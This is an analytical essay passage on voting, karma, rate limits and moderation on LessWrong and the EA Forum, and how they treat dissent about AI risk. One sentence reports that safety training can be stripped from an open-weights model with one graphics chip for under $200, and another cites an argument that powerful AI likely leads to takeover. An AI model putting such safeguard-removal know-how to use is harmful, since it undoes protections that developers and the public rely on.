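One of the site's developers later gave the first objection some support. The developer wrote that agreement voting helped "a bit" to distinguish groupthink from approval but did not contain groupthink, because people still feel drawn to strongly upvote whatever their side says. The developer had once considered giving users a large, satisfying button that had no effect on long-term karma, and a smaller, duller one for comments that deserved attention.

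The agreement score is also hard to interpret. Agreement votes are weighted too, and soon after the launch a user noticed a comment at −10 after one vote. A score of 0 might mean that nobody voted, or that twenty people agreed and twenty disagreed. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, avoids part of this problem by displaying the ratio of "agree" to "disagree" votes.

If people mixed up the two judgements completely, overall karma and agreement karma would move together. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an analysis written in the feature's first year on the EA Forum, reports a strong relationship between the two scores there, with a few striking exceptions. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for LessWrong.

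A strong relationship between the two scores doesn't prove that people upvote comments because they agree with them. True comments may be both more useful and easier to agree with. A reader of the analysis pointed out that the number of readers also affects both scores. Suppose 100 people read one comment and 1,000 read another. On both comments, upvotes exceed downvotes by 10% of readers, and agreement votes exceed disagreement votes by 5%. The first comment ends with scores of 10 and 5, and the second with 100 and 50. The two scores rise together even if no reader let agreement influence their overall vote. A better test would divide each score by the number of people who voted and check whether the relationship remained.

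### A planted comment on LessWrong

*LW anchoring experiment*, by the pseudonymous writer gwern, describes the closest thing to a herding experiment on LessWrong itself. The experiment began with a conversation in February 2012, when another user noticed that the first comment on high-scoring articles often began with the word "upvoted". Such comments may have persuaded later readers to upvote, or good articles may have attracted them.

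Gwern registered a second account, Rhwawn, and gave it a history of ordinary comments so that it would look genuine. Each time he published a post, he flipped a coin and used Rhwawn to post the first comment. The comment said "Upvoted" on heads and "Downvoted" on tails, followed by a stock reason such as "just enough math" or "not enough math". According to his page, he cast no actual vote from the account. He recorded each post's karma after 30 days.

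Because he didn't post often, gwern also invited eight other frequent authors to take part, and those who accepted used the same account on their own posts. By September 2012 he had lost interest in the question. He ended up with 17 posts:

| First comment | Posts | Mean karma of post | Median karma of post | Estimated mean score of the planted comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" | 8 | 44 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
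| "Upvoted", without one outlier | 7 | 33 | 22 | – |
| "Downvoted" | 9 | 21 | 19 | −6.4 |

The outlier is a post by Yvain (the writer Scott Alexander) that scored 120. Without it, the averages still differ by 12 points, but the medians differ by only 3. A test that compares the posts' ranks gives a p-value of 0.11 with the outlier and 0.20 without it, so the difference is not statistically significant in either case. Gwern also tried a model that gave a tiny p-value, but among the posts that received criticism, the variance in scores was more than six times what the model allows.

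The experiment was too small to have much chance of detecting a realistic effect. If a favourable first comment raised karma by 25%, as the planted upvotes did on the news site, the difference would be about 5 points. The posts' karma varied so widely, even without the outlier, that gwern would have needed roughly 150 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. He makes a similar point and regards the results as some evidence of an effect.

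Some participants also failed to follow the procedure consistently. In the discussion of *LW anchoring experiment maybe*, gwern's post about the results on LessWrong, one participant admitted forgetting to plant comments after the beginning of the experiment, and gwern replied that others had lapsed as well. Forgetting to flip the coin would not bias the comparison, but if anyone flipped tails and then put off criticising their own post, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

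The clearer result was that readers scored the planted criticism about 6 points lower than the planted praise, although the stock reasons were equally empty in both. Gwern takes this to mean that LessWrong is hostile to poorly argued criticism but not to "fluffy praise". The experiment included no well-argued criticism, so it shows a double standard only for poorly argued comments. The low scores may also have weakened the main test. The old site hid comments below −4, so many later readers probably never saw the negative comments that were supposed to influence them.

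### Scores before the text

Turner's 2026 critique mentions gwern's experiment but wrongly says that the second account voted on the articles as well as commenting. Turner argues correctly that the result rules out only very strong herding. Another limitation is that the experiment tested the effect of a comment, whereas his complaint is about numbers. LessWrong shows the author's name and both scores before the text, and Turner suggests that an agreement score of +25 may influence a reader more than one stranger's remark.

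Turner thinks the most important change is to hide both scores for the first hour after someone posts a comment, so that one early strong vote can't set off a run of others. He would also move the author's name and both scores below the text, along with the small icons readers use to react to particular lines, because the icons make him wonder, before he has finished a sentence, who reacted to it. He uses a browser filter to hide the scores for himself, and sometimes sends readers to his personal website so they can read his work without the reactions.

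Habryka replied that people need scores to decide what to read. He reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past, and whether a comment is at +2 or +35 makes a huge difference to whether he reads it. Sorting by a hidden score wouldn't be enough, because the site has to mix low-scoring posts with high-scoring ones to find out what people think of them. The site's newer feed already shows scores at the bottom of each comment, which works because the feed shortens long comments, so the bottom is always close by.

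Turner had anticipated part of this reply and moved further towards it in the discussion. He came to favour keeping karma at the top, where it helps readers choose what to read, and moving the agreement score to the bottom. Readers would still expect a high-karma comment to be good, but they might be less inclined to agree with it before reading it. One objection was that the scores should stay side by side because this teaches newcomers that LessWrong distinguishes approval from agreement.

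Another participant asked why the team didn't run an A/B test, which would show different versions of the site to users at random. Habryka answered that he had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and had learned basically nothing useful from them. One difficulty is the lack of data, since even very popular posts tend to have only five to ten top-level comments. A test would therefore likely be slow or inconclusive, but that doesn't show that the current display is harmless.

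Habryka's third argument was that visible scores let people correct for unlucky downvotes. He often sees a comment or post with a negative score that seems to have annoyed someone by accident. He gives it a strong upvote, which he often removes once other people have upvoted it. If he couldn't see the score, he wouldn't know which ones needed his vote. Turner replied that a good comment should recover by itself on average. He added that someone who does this may just disagree with the downvoters and, confident that they are wrong, assume they voted out of irritation. Habryka ended up open to hiding early scores on comments, but not on posts, where a few early downvotes do more damage.

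Rescuing a post counteracts the unlucky early votes that start a wrong cascade, but only if someone with a heavy vote sees the post in time and thinks it is worth saving. A post whose argument most experienced users think is plainly wrong has fewer potential rescuers, even if its low score is partly bad luck.

Readers can already hide each username until they move the cursor over it. One user turned this setting on after joining the site, felt less motivated to read anything, and switched it off about a week later. Other participants in the discussion suggested changing how votes count. The site could give less weight to votes from people who had already seen the score, much as Taylor and colleagues proposed for people who had seen the name. Alternatively, it could test each voter for herding by adding random noise to the displayed scores and checking whose votes followed the noise.

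### Voting again on old posts

Once a year, LessWrong's users vote on the best posts from an earlier year, which gives them a partial check on their first reactions. Of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, users nominated 671. To become a finalist, a post needed at least one written review and a positive vote total, and 196 qualified. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The site displays the top 50 as the best of the year.

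The team has changed how it weights review votes several times. In the first review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Later, everyone could vote, but those users' votes counted three times as much. Since the review of 2023's posts, the site has multiplied each person's review votes by the strength of their strong vote. The organiser explained in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* that the old cut-off gave too much power to people with 1,000 karma and too little to those who had shown good judgement for much longer.

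Weighting may matter less here than people who argue about it assume. In the second year, the organisers compared the results among users with at least 1,000 karma with those among all voters, and found no major differences in roughly the top ten posts or the top fifty. But a review post collects many votes. On a comment with few votes, two people can determine the score, as the example of the ten newcomers shows.

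A user compared review votes with karma for 74 posts from 2018. The correlation was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that, in this user's view, had suffered because of who wrote it. Even the higher figure means karma accounts for only about 18% of the variation in review votes. But the comparison covers only posts that reached the final vote. The correlation would probably be higher across all the year's posts, including those that everyone ignored.

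Another user noticed that the two measures rose together up to about 150 karma, after which the pattern became unclear. Herding could explain this, if some posts reached very high scores because people copied earlier votes. A developer suggested a different cause, which is that every vote counted at the voter's full strength until June 2018, and this may have inflated the scores of popular posts. The review is also not an independent check, because its voters are largely the people whose votes produced the karma, and they are more likely to have read the posts with high karma.

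The review of 2023's posts included arguments on several sides of the debate about AI risk. Yudkowsky's "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" came sixth. "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'", a detailed attack on his reasons for expecting catastrophe, came 87th, outside the top 50. "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", which challenges a popular approach to making AI safe, came 26th. Either bias or a difference in quality could explain the gap between the first two. Nobody has asked judges from both camps to compare them.

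## What happened to dissent about AI risk on LessWrong

Two of the highest-scoring posts in LessWrong's history disagree with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation. Among other things, he disputed that its staff were exceptionally rational, a claim supporters used to argue for funding it. In 2022, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

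LessWrong voters upvoted both posts heavily, which suggests they did not punish disagreement as such. Karnofsky's critique was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site, according to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a post by the developer Raymond Arnold. About six months after it appeared, Christiano's post had 777 points, while a detailed argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover had 310.

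### Critics who think the risk is small

Neither post shows how the site treats people who think AI risk is small. Karnofsky mainly criticised an organisation. Christiano began by agreeing that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and later that year put the total risk at around 10–20%.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disagree with the site's majority much more deeply. In "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope (2023) had already argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that human values are not especially complex and that current training methods can teach them to an AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares support their case with theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence.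 Matthew Barnett has a high reputation on LessWrong.

An exchange about "AI is easy to control" shows how voters can treat such a critic. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) welcomed the essay as substantive but rejected its optimism. In the comments, Belrose defended the essay, and Sam Marks, another researcher, listed his own disagreements with it.

| Contribution | View of AI risk | Karma | Agreement |
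|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's post | Criticises an organisation that works on it | Long the site's highest | – |
| Christiano's post | Serious, but disputes Yudkowsky's reasons | 777 | – |
| Cotra's post | Serious | 310 | – |
| Byrnes's post | Serious | 79 | – |
| Marks's comment | Serious | 22 | +14 |
| Belrose's comment | Small | 18 | −57 |

The last three rows give the scores displayed on the Alignment Forum, so they can't be compared with the 777 and 310. Belrose earned nearly as much karma as Marks, although readers agreed with him and strongly disagreed with her. LessWrong's designers hoped for this when they separated karma from agreement votes. But she was defending her own essay, so even readers who thought she was wrong had a reason to want her reply near the top. A stranger making the same points might have earned less karma. Sceptics can also outscore their critics, as on the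 EA Forum, where Soares's *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* ended at −17 and Pope's reply to it at +18.

A critique can score well without getting a serious answer. One user complained that Yudkowsky had brushed Pope off after Pope had engaged with his arguments in detail. Another replied that Yudkowsky had answered many critics over the years and that his offer to respond to one point of Pope's choosing was reasonable.

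These examples also have a selection problem, because their authors were already well known, and Taylor and colleagues found that a well-regarded name attracts upvotes. In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, one user said that his points had long been bubbling beneath the surface. Another said that earlier critics without his status had posted in a less prominent part of the site, where readers almost ignored them. Karnofsky may simply have made the case better. But Yudkowsky also received his critique warmly, which a less prominent critic could not count on.

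Known critics may also be the only people who try to dissent. One user told Yudkowsky that a large proportion of people, perhaps everyone except regulars like Christiano, took his posts to mean that they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution. We would need to look at ordinary posts by ordinary users to find out how LessWrong treats dissent.

### The double standard for middling work

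Arnold describes how he thinks voters treat different kinds of contribution:

| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the consensus | Somewhat upvoted, or heavily if funny or moving | Upvoted |
| Contrarian | Somewhat downvoted, or heavily if rude | Heavily upvoted |

He adds that some contrarian posts of medium quality get moderate upvotes. In his experience, people who complain of downvotes for their opinions have usually argued badly or repeated old points without addressing the standard replies. He bases this on moderating the site, where the team reviews about 20 posts and comments by newer users each day, but he doesn't report any counts.

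If Arnold is right, voting on LessWrong suppresses weak dissent but not excellent dissent. By his account, a weak comment gains karma if it shares the consensus and loses karma if it doesn't, while an excellent critic of the consensus gets more karma than an equally good defender. Arnold calls it a fair question whether weak consensus comments should be upvoted, and says he basically trusts the karma system to separate plausibly good comments from those the site should have less of.

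An early LessWrong thread about karma and mainstream positions, *Meta*, places the double standard a little higher up the scale. The user who started it thought very good critiques did well and very bad mainstream comments did badly. By their account, moderately good mainstream comments earned solid positive scores, while similar contrary ones stayed between 0 and 2. Moderately poor mainstream comments stayed between −1 and 0, while contrary ones went well below zero.

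Some users had the same impression, but others had experienced the opposite. One of them had criticised the site's views on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), on a sudden explosion in AI's abilities and on statistical reasoning, and almost all of those comments had positive scores. This user partly credited using the site's own vocabulary and admitting weaknesses in the argument. Those habits may well be good writing, but they also mean that critics have to learn a style the majority already uses.

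Others suspected that timing was a factor, because the scores of contrary comments sometimes fell within minutes and recovered over the next few days. One user attributed the early drop to conformists who checked the site obsessively. Another blamed the person being argued with, who was likely to see a reply first and take it personally. In either case, a comment's score would be misleading on the first day.

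A user in the discussion of Karnofsky's critique compared two comments from one exchange that seemed about equally rude and equally well argued. One told someone "I'm starting to hate that you've become a fixture here" and had a score of +10, while the other called someone an idiot and had a score of −7. The user took this as a sign that readers forgive rudeness from their own side, but still thought most people who blamed downvotes on their unpopular opinions had argued badly or been uncivil.

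All these reports depend on someone's judgement that two comments were equally good, and people tend to overrate arguments for their own side. The reports are consistent with Arnold's claim that a weak contrary comment does worse than a weak mainstream one, but they differ from his account and from each other on how good a contrary comment can be and still be at a disadvantage. This matters because most comments are of middling quality, and since 2023 the site has used comment scores to decide how often people may write.

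### Automatic rate limits

The team's daily review of new and downvoted users took about 20 minutes, and Arnold found deciding when to step in emotionally exhausting. The case for automation seemed stronger after April 2023, when Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and other AI news brought in many newcomers.

Until their total karma reaches 5, new users may write at most three comments a day and two posts a week. If their karma falls below zero, the limit drops to one comment a day and one post every two weeks, even if only one person has downvoted them. Arnold compares this to getting caught in a spam filter and apologises to newcomers who posted in good faith.

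For everyone else, the software adds up the karma on a user's last 20 posts and comments, leaving out the user's votes for their own work. It also counts how many different people have downvoted any of them. The list dated 25 January 2025 sets these limits on comments:

| Recent karma | Minimum downvoters | Total karma | Comments allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | None | Under 2,000 | 3 a day |
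| −1 or less | 3 | Any | 1 an hour |
| −5 or less | 4 | Any | 1 a day |
| −15 or less | 4 | 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| −30 or less, from the past month | 5 | −1 or less | 1 a week |

Similar rules restrict posts. A user at −15 with four downvoters may publish only one post a week. A user at −60 with five downvoters and negative total karma may publish only one every four weeks. Most comment limits don't apply under the user's own posts, but the hourly limit does.

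Suppose a user's last 19 comments each have 1 point. The user then makes an unpopular claim about AI in a busy thread, and that comment falls to −24. The 20 comments now total 19 − 24 = −5 points. If at least four people have downvoted any of them, the user can write only one comment a day. Three people with strong votes worth 8 points each could cause the whole drop, and the fourth may have downvoted a different comment weeks earlier.

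If the user's next comments also score 1 point each, they replace old comments with the same score, and the sum stays at −5. The limit then lasts for 20 more comments, or 20 days, until the low-scoring comment drops out of the count. A single comment with 2 points would raise the sum to −4 and allow the user three comments a day. The limit therefore eases sooner for users whose comments readers like than for users they ignore.

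This example follows the published list, but according to an edit to Arnold's post, the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma. The list sets that condition only for the harshest steps, so it is unclear whether an established user in this position would still be limited to one comment a day. About a year later, a user who had been unable to match his own limit to the list found current limits on the site's moderation page. He thought he was under the one that allows three comments a day unless a user's last 20 posts and comments total at least 2 points, which matches the first row of the table.

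These rules can turn a small double standard into a large difference in how often users may comment. Suppose two users with 300 karma each write 20 mediocre comments, and readers give the one who shares the consensus 1 point per comment and the other −1. The first user then has recent karma of 20 and can comment without a limit, while the second has −20 and, if four people downvoted the comments, can comment only once every three days.

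One user whom the software had limited replied to Arnold with ironic tips. He advised against answering a foolish comment, because a few strong downvotes from its author could trigger a limit. He warned that comments nobody votes on are also risky, because they push older, well-liked comments out of the count. Users who are already limited, he said, should post such comments to push out their bad scores. He also advised against stating a true fact that few readers know, because readers will mark it as wrong and then downvote it. This last problem could particularly affect technical arguments about AI, which only a few readers may be able to check.

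Arnold admitted that the downvoter test, meant to stop one angry person from silencing another, didn't work very well. People who write a lot collect downvoters even if most readers like their work. Someone with 2 points of recent karma and four past downvoters already meets the test, and one strong downvote of 8 points takes them to about −6. Arnold suggested asking downvoters separately whether they wanted the person to comment less, and counting only those who said yes. The user doubted that voters would answer objectively or look through the person's history first.

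Arnold agreed that the software should probably not have limited this user. He said he wanted to stop mediocre writing without stopping work that was controversial or hard to evaluate, and that even one case of stopping such work could reasonably count as too many. The limit had disappeared by then.

The moderators' main defence is that the limits affect very few people, though the moderator who said this added that the number needed checking. The same moderator acknowledged that a rule can discourage people it is never applied to, but doubted that mild and rare penalties would have much of this effect. The moderator suggested publishing a list of past limits, which would show how many users the software has limited but not how many kept quiet to avoid being limited.

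### The wave of spring 2024

In spring 2024, the moderators tried another rule. The software flagged anyone who had received about five downvotes from experienced users (those with more than 1,000 karma) on comments from the past year that already had negative scores. Moderators then reviewed each case, a step that the automatic limits skip, and decided that 60% of the flagged users should be limited and 40% should not. One moderator said that the rule didn't have "an amazing track record so far".

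One of the limited users searched the list for a pattern and found both people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. He knew that the people who ran the site were very worried, and had expected them to limit those who weren't. Of the roughly 15 users he described, he counted at least four as worried. One sceptic had a heavily downvoted comment about AI, but some of the other sceptics seemed to have been limited for something else, such as a post defending religion. He still thought some of the most intelligent people on the list held mainstream views on AI, and pointed to what he called a "wall of downvotes" on Belrose's work.

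His list is decent evidence that the moderators did not limit only sceptics. It doesn't rule out bias, because it doesn't show how many sceptics and non-sceptics were writing. Suppose a site has 160 active users who are worried about AI and 40 who are not, and moderators limit four from each group. Both groups appear equally on the list, but the moderators have limited 10% of the sceptics and only 2.5% of the worried users. Even that gap could come from a difference in the quality of their comments.

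Habryka replied that he tries hard not to build an echo chamber and applies a higher standard before limiting people who disagree with him. He said he judges people by how they reason, not by their conclusions, and invited users to object if they saw moderators do otherwise. He added that sincere effort doesn't protect someone whose comments lower the quality of discussion, and that he owes explanations to established users but mostly not to new ones.

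Method and conclusion are hard to separate in arguments about AI risk. A newcomer may reject the long chains of theoretical reasoning behind many forecasts of catastrophe and ask for experimental evidence instead. Habryka could sincerely see this as a failure to understand how LessWrong users reason, while the newcomer sees it as the point of disagreement. The burden also falls mainly on newcomers, who have had little time to earn karma or an explanation.

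The complainant noticed that many limited users never wrote the 20 further comments needed to clear a bad score. One user said they had stopped participating because of a limit and that better conversations were happening elsewhere. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, downvoted news commenters responded by posting more. LessWrong's rules prevent downvoted users from doing this, so the same anger may be more likely to make them leave.

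### The ban of Said Achmiz

In 2025, Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. Achmiz had long commented on other users' posts, often to ask for a definition or an example, and kept asking if he found the answer inadequate. According to a participant in a later discussion, he almost never wrote about AI. His case is relevant to dissent about AI risk because it concerns how much demanding criticism the site will accept when that criticism discourages authors.

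The moderators had been arguing with him for most of a decade. In *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, a 2023 ruling, they placed him among the users who drew the most complaints and said they had spent hundreds of hours deciding how to moderate him and one other person. Habryka had once suggested offering him $10,000 to $100,000 to change his style or comment less.

Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, says that people often described LessWrong to him in one of two ways. Some valued it because it forced them to get their arguments in order. Others put great effort into a post, only for commenters to attack a minor point with contempt. He thought both descriptions were accurate and that Achmiz had helped create both impressions.

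His main argument is that a critical comment takes much less time to write than a reply that readers will accept, about a fifth as long by his guess. At that rate, a critic who spends ten minutes on each of six questions creates five hours of work for the author. The critic can leave at any time, but an author who doesn't answer may look unable to answer. Because Achmiz phrased his criticisms as questions, authors also found it hard to object to the judgement they sensed behind the questions.

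Habryka thinks voting made this worse. Many readers vote on the first comment in a thread, and criticism there usually gets upvotes. He believes that by the third or fourth reply, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users whose votes count for more. An author who looks at the scores to see what LessWrong users think may be seeing the opinion of a handful of people. Habryka doesn't look at individual votes and says he isn't sure that this is what happened.

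Authors with enough karma could already ban Achmiz from their own posts. Habryka says Achmiz publicly accused authors who used this power of acting in bad faith, and did so again after a three-month rate limit.

Davis (2026), in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, disputes that post's facts and reasoning. Zack Davis is a long-standing LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, who helped him find confused passages in his drafts. Davis examined Habryka's earlier claim that Achmiz had discouraged dozens of authors, including Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz turned positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

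Habryka answered that he remembered conversations with both men, and Alexander said he trusted Habryka's memory. Davis found several authors who disliked Achmiz's comments, but only one, Duncan Sabien, who had clearly held back work because of him. Habryka said he would have made the same decision even if no prominent authors had complained. Davis replied that if Achmiz was doing as much damage as Habryka believed, there should have been plenty of such complaints.

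Davis also rejects the argument from effort. Checking a claim is usually easier than producing one, so good questions will often take less time than good answers. In Davis's view, an honest author should welcome a question that exposes a flaw, and can downvote a bad question without answering it. Eight users had banned Achmiz from their posts, and Davis thinks this option was enough to protect anyone who didn't want his comments.

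Much of the dispute depends on whether readers can tell good questions from bad ones and vote accordingly. Davis is right that authors can safely ignore bad questions if readers do this. But if a few committed people control the scores deep in a thread, ignoring a question may harm an author more than Davis thinks. LessWrong could test this with its voting records, which would show how many people vote at each level of a thread and how concentrated those votes are.

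Losing a critic may be particularly harmful in debates about AI risk, where asking for definitions and examples is one of the few ways to expose a weak claim before events can test it. But the field also needs people willing to develop unfinished ideas in public, and such ideas are the easiest to attack. It is equally hard to count the posts that authors never wrote and the questions that critics never asked.

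Reactions to the ban were mixed. One commenter on *Banning Said Achmiz* called it a critical step backwards for the site. In 2026, another user said that the site had become less useful to them over the past year, but they weren't sure how much the ban had contributed. A third had considered writing about some unusual ideas about language models but expected downvotes and silence, and usually put this to themselves as "but Said got banned". Others thought that Achmiz had done the site more harm than good, and one said they avoided a different community because he was active there.

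In his essay, Davis accuses the moderators of misrepresentation and says he holds them in extreme disdain. The essay has 70 points in a list of links under *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, the 2018 post announcing that authors could ban commenters. Voters were evidently willing to upvote a harsh attack on the people who run the site, at least from an author with more than a hundred posts.

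### Which claims gained ground

What a forum discusses also changes for reasons other than votes and moderation. Researchers measured how LessWrong's discussion of AI risk changed around the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. They analysed 884 posts tagged as being about AI risk or alignment, from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

The researchers first read a small sample closely and found two ways of describing the danger. Some posts were abstract arguments about future machines that might escape control and wipe out humanity. Others covered tangible risks, such as criminals using existing models to write malware. One of these showed that anyone with a single graphics chip and less than $200 could remove the safety training from a model whose weights were public.

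The researchers classified the rest by writing 32 typical sentences for each kind of risk and having a program measure which set each post resembled more. The program matched the researchers' agreed answers on 85% of a 40-post test sample. Pairs of human coders had agreed only 80% of the time before discussing their answers, partly because many posts mixed both kinds of risk.

The share of posts mainly about tangible risks rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. The increase remained when the researchers counted only the posts the program had classified with the highest confidence. The shift around GPT-4 was smaller and no longer statistically significant under their strictest criteria. Abstract arguments still made up most of the discussion.

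The timing makes outside events a plausible explanation. People could test ChatGPT themselves, and a working attack on a real model is public evidence that can break an information cascade. Most authors whose posts the program could place only loosely had written about both kinds of risk, so the site had not simply split into two camps. But the comparison has no control group, and many new users arrived during the same period, so the shift could reflect who was writing as much as existing users changing their minds. The GPT-4 comparison is even harder to interpret because ChatGPT had come out only three and a half months earlier.

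The study also measures what people wrote about, not which claims readers accepted. Writers in both categories treat AI as dangerous, so the results don't show whether scepticism grew or declined. The researchers did collect each post's votes and its author's karma. Someone could use those data to add a category for sceptical posts and check whether they score lower than other posts by authors with similar karma. They would still need blind ratings from both camps to rule out post quality as the reason for any gap.

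## Karma, anonymous critics and opinion polls on the EA Forum

Someone who attacks a popular argument on LessWrong risks losing karma. On the EA Forum, which shares LessWrong's code, the same person may also be arguing with people who will decide on their next job or grant. The community is small enough for this to matter. In early 2023, the forum's staff estimated that it had a little under 10,000 monthly users, of whom 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented.

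### Jobs, grants and the forum

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They describe how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads online debates about AI, chooses a career to match, and ends up building language models at a tech company while still reading safety research posted on the same forums.

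These people also share funders. The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, funded many of the community's organisations and projects in 2022, until the exchange went bankrupt later that year. The foundation Open Philanthropy has long been the largest funder in much of the field. A critical post about a research group may therefore reach its staff, its funder and its rivals for the next grant within a day.

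Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe these connections, not to measure whether a pending grant application makes someone less willing to criticise. A close community can also spread good ideas quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

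The forum's voting rules protect voters better than critics. Votes are private, and even administrators don't normally know who cast them, though they may check if they suspect mass downvoting. The forum's guide discourages recruiting friends or colleagues to vote on a post, especially to downvote criticism of one's own work. But an employee who thinks a critique of her employer is badly argued can downvote it without breaking any rule or revealing her name, while the critic's name stays on the post.

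### The argument over heavier votes

Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked readers whether votes should count for more as the voter's karma grows, as they do on the EA Forum and LessWrong. He worried about the same feedback loop as on LessWrong, in which people with popular opinions gain more voting power. He added that downvotes hide dissenting comments and discourage the people who wrote them from writing more.

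Readers answered by placing markers on a line from "disagree" to "agree", 67 in all. Of the twelve commenters whose positions are displayed, nine agreed that votes should scale with karma and three disagreed. Several supporters wanted a gentler scale than the current one, or a cap at some level of karma.

The commenters chose to take part, so the nine-to-three split is a poor estimate of what all readers think. Bob Jacobs, the firmest opponent, pointed out that people who dislike the karma system tend to leave, as he largely had. He said that when he argued against claims about innate racial differences, people also downvoted his older posts, which cost him voting power. Another user replied that the forum bans such retaliation and urged him to report it. Jacobs answered that he had already raised the problem, and that nobody would notice small-scale retaliation.

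Toby Tremlett, one of the forum's moderators, defended the karma system as helping to keep moderation manageable. He usually agrees with the negative scores he sees on posts, and when he thinks voters have downvoted something good, he strongly upvotes it. A user called titotal doubted that the forum needs this help, since it gets about 10 posts and 30 comments a day, while volunteers moderate a Reddit board about Excel that is roughly three times as active. Another user, Jason, replied that the Excel board probably never has to deal with anything like the collapse of FTX.

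Jason still asked for evidence that steep weighting hides bad posts more reliably than mild weighting would, and nobody supplied any. He was more concerned that users decide for themselves when to vote strongly. Someone with 1,000 karma who does so often can have more influence than he has with his 9-point vote. He gave two examples of votes that would produce a score of −6, and suggested counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. The last column applies his rule:

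| Votes cast | Voters in favour | Score now | Score under Jason's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine normal upvotes of 2; strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 | 9 of 12 | −6 | +5 |
| Four strong upvotes of 6; five strong downvotes of 6 | 4 of 9 | −6 | −2 |

In the top row, three people overrule nine, and the nine cannot tell that they are the majority. In the bottom row, the voters are almost evenly split. Jason would also require downvoters to clearly outnumber upvoters before the site hid anything, which would probably keep the second comment visible too.

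As on LessWrong, the scale keeps Howard's loop weak. Knight Lee, another user, imagined two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. If vote weight rose in direct proportion to karma, the larger faction's comments would soon score 4 times as high as the smaller one's, then 8 times, then 16. On the actual scale, doubling a user's karma adds only about one point to a strong vote. If the smaller faction's strong votes are worth 6 points, the ratio levels off at around 2.4 to 1, not far above the 2 to 1 that equal votes would give. The larger faction's advantage comes mostly from its size, so a dissenting minority would still be at a disadvantage even if every vote counted the same.

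Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said giving every user's vote equal weight would help only if some valuable posts that now score badly would then score well. He guessed that the present penalty for dissent is fairly minor. Abraham Rowe had expected to see more evidence of entrenchment by then, and said controversial ideas still change minds on the forum. Another commenter proposed checking whether the most upvoted posts match the views of the users with the most karma, but doubted that those users had a single view, since the second-highest account belonged to Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the organisation that runs the forum. High-karma users could disagree about institutions and still agree that AI is dangerous, so AI risk would need a separate check.

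### Topics that karma overrates

All ten of the highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. Two members of the forum's staff published these figures in January 2023 and attributed the pattern to the way scores add up. Most people who vote on a post vote up, so its score largely depends on how many readers feel able to judge it. Nearly everyone can have an opinion about a scandal or the site's font, including the large majority who can't assess a method for making AI systems safer.

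High scores then keep the broad posts on the front page, where they collect more votes. The staff worried that newcomers reading the top posts would get the wrong idea of what the community valued. Authors might also get the wrong idea if a quick complaint about fonts earned more karma than months of research. One reader noted that the formula treats 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes the same as 20 upvotes and no downvotes, even though the second post may have pleased nearly everyone it was meant for.

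Other readers defended the popular posts. One found high karma useful as a sign that an article was interesting and easy to follow. Another feared that calling such discussions "lowest common denominator" could become a way to shut down debates, especially those started by newer users.

The staff then tested a separate section for community posts, lower on the front page, and removed comments on those posts from the feed of recent discussion. Only moderators and their helpers could label a post as community, because the staff expected authors to avoid the label. In March 2023, the team announced in *Design changes and the community section* that it would keep the section but collapse it by default. Feedback had been overwhelmingly positive. Community posts were still among the most viewed, and one discussion of a *Time* article had 159 comments.

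A commenter objected that comparing engagement before and after the change could not show what the change had caused. Another thought the results conflicted, because readers said they felt freed from community drama but engagement with it had apparently not fallen much. The team later tested a different change more rigorously by showing a third of users a slower-moving front page.

The community section affects critics of the movement's institutions more than people who doubt that AI is dangerous. A post arguing that an AI safety organisation wastes money would probably count as a community post, while one arguing that AI will stay under control should appear in the main list. The team considered exempting organisations' updates about their own work, but decided against it because posts criticising those organisations would have stayed in the lower section. One user later argued that the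 section had reduced criticism anyway. A staff member replied that fewer posts compete for space there, so each stays visible for longer. Another said newcomers were less likely to see these posts, by design.

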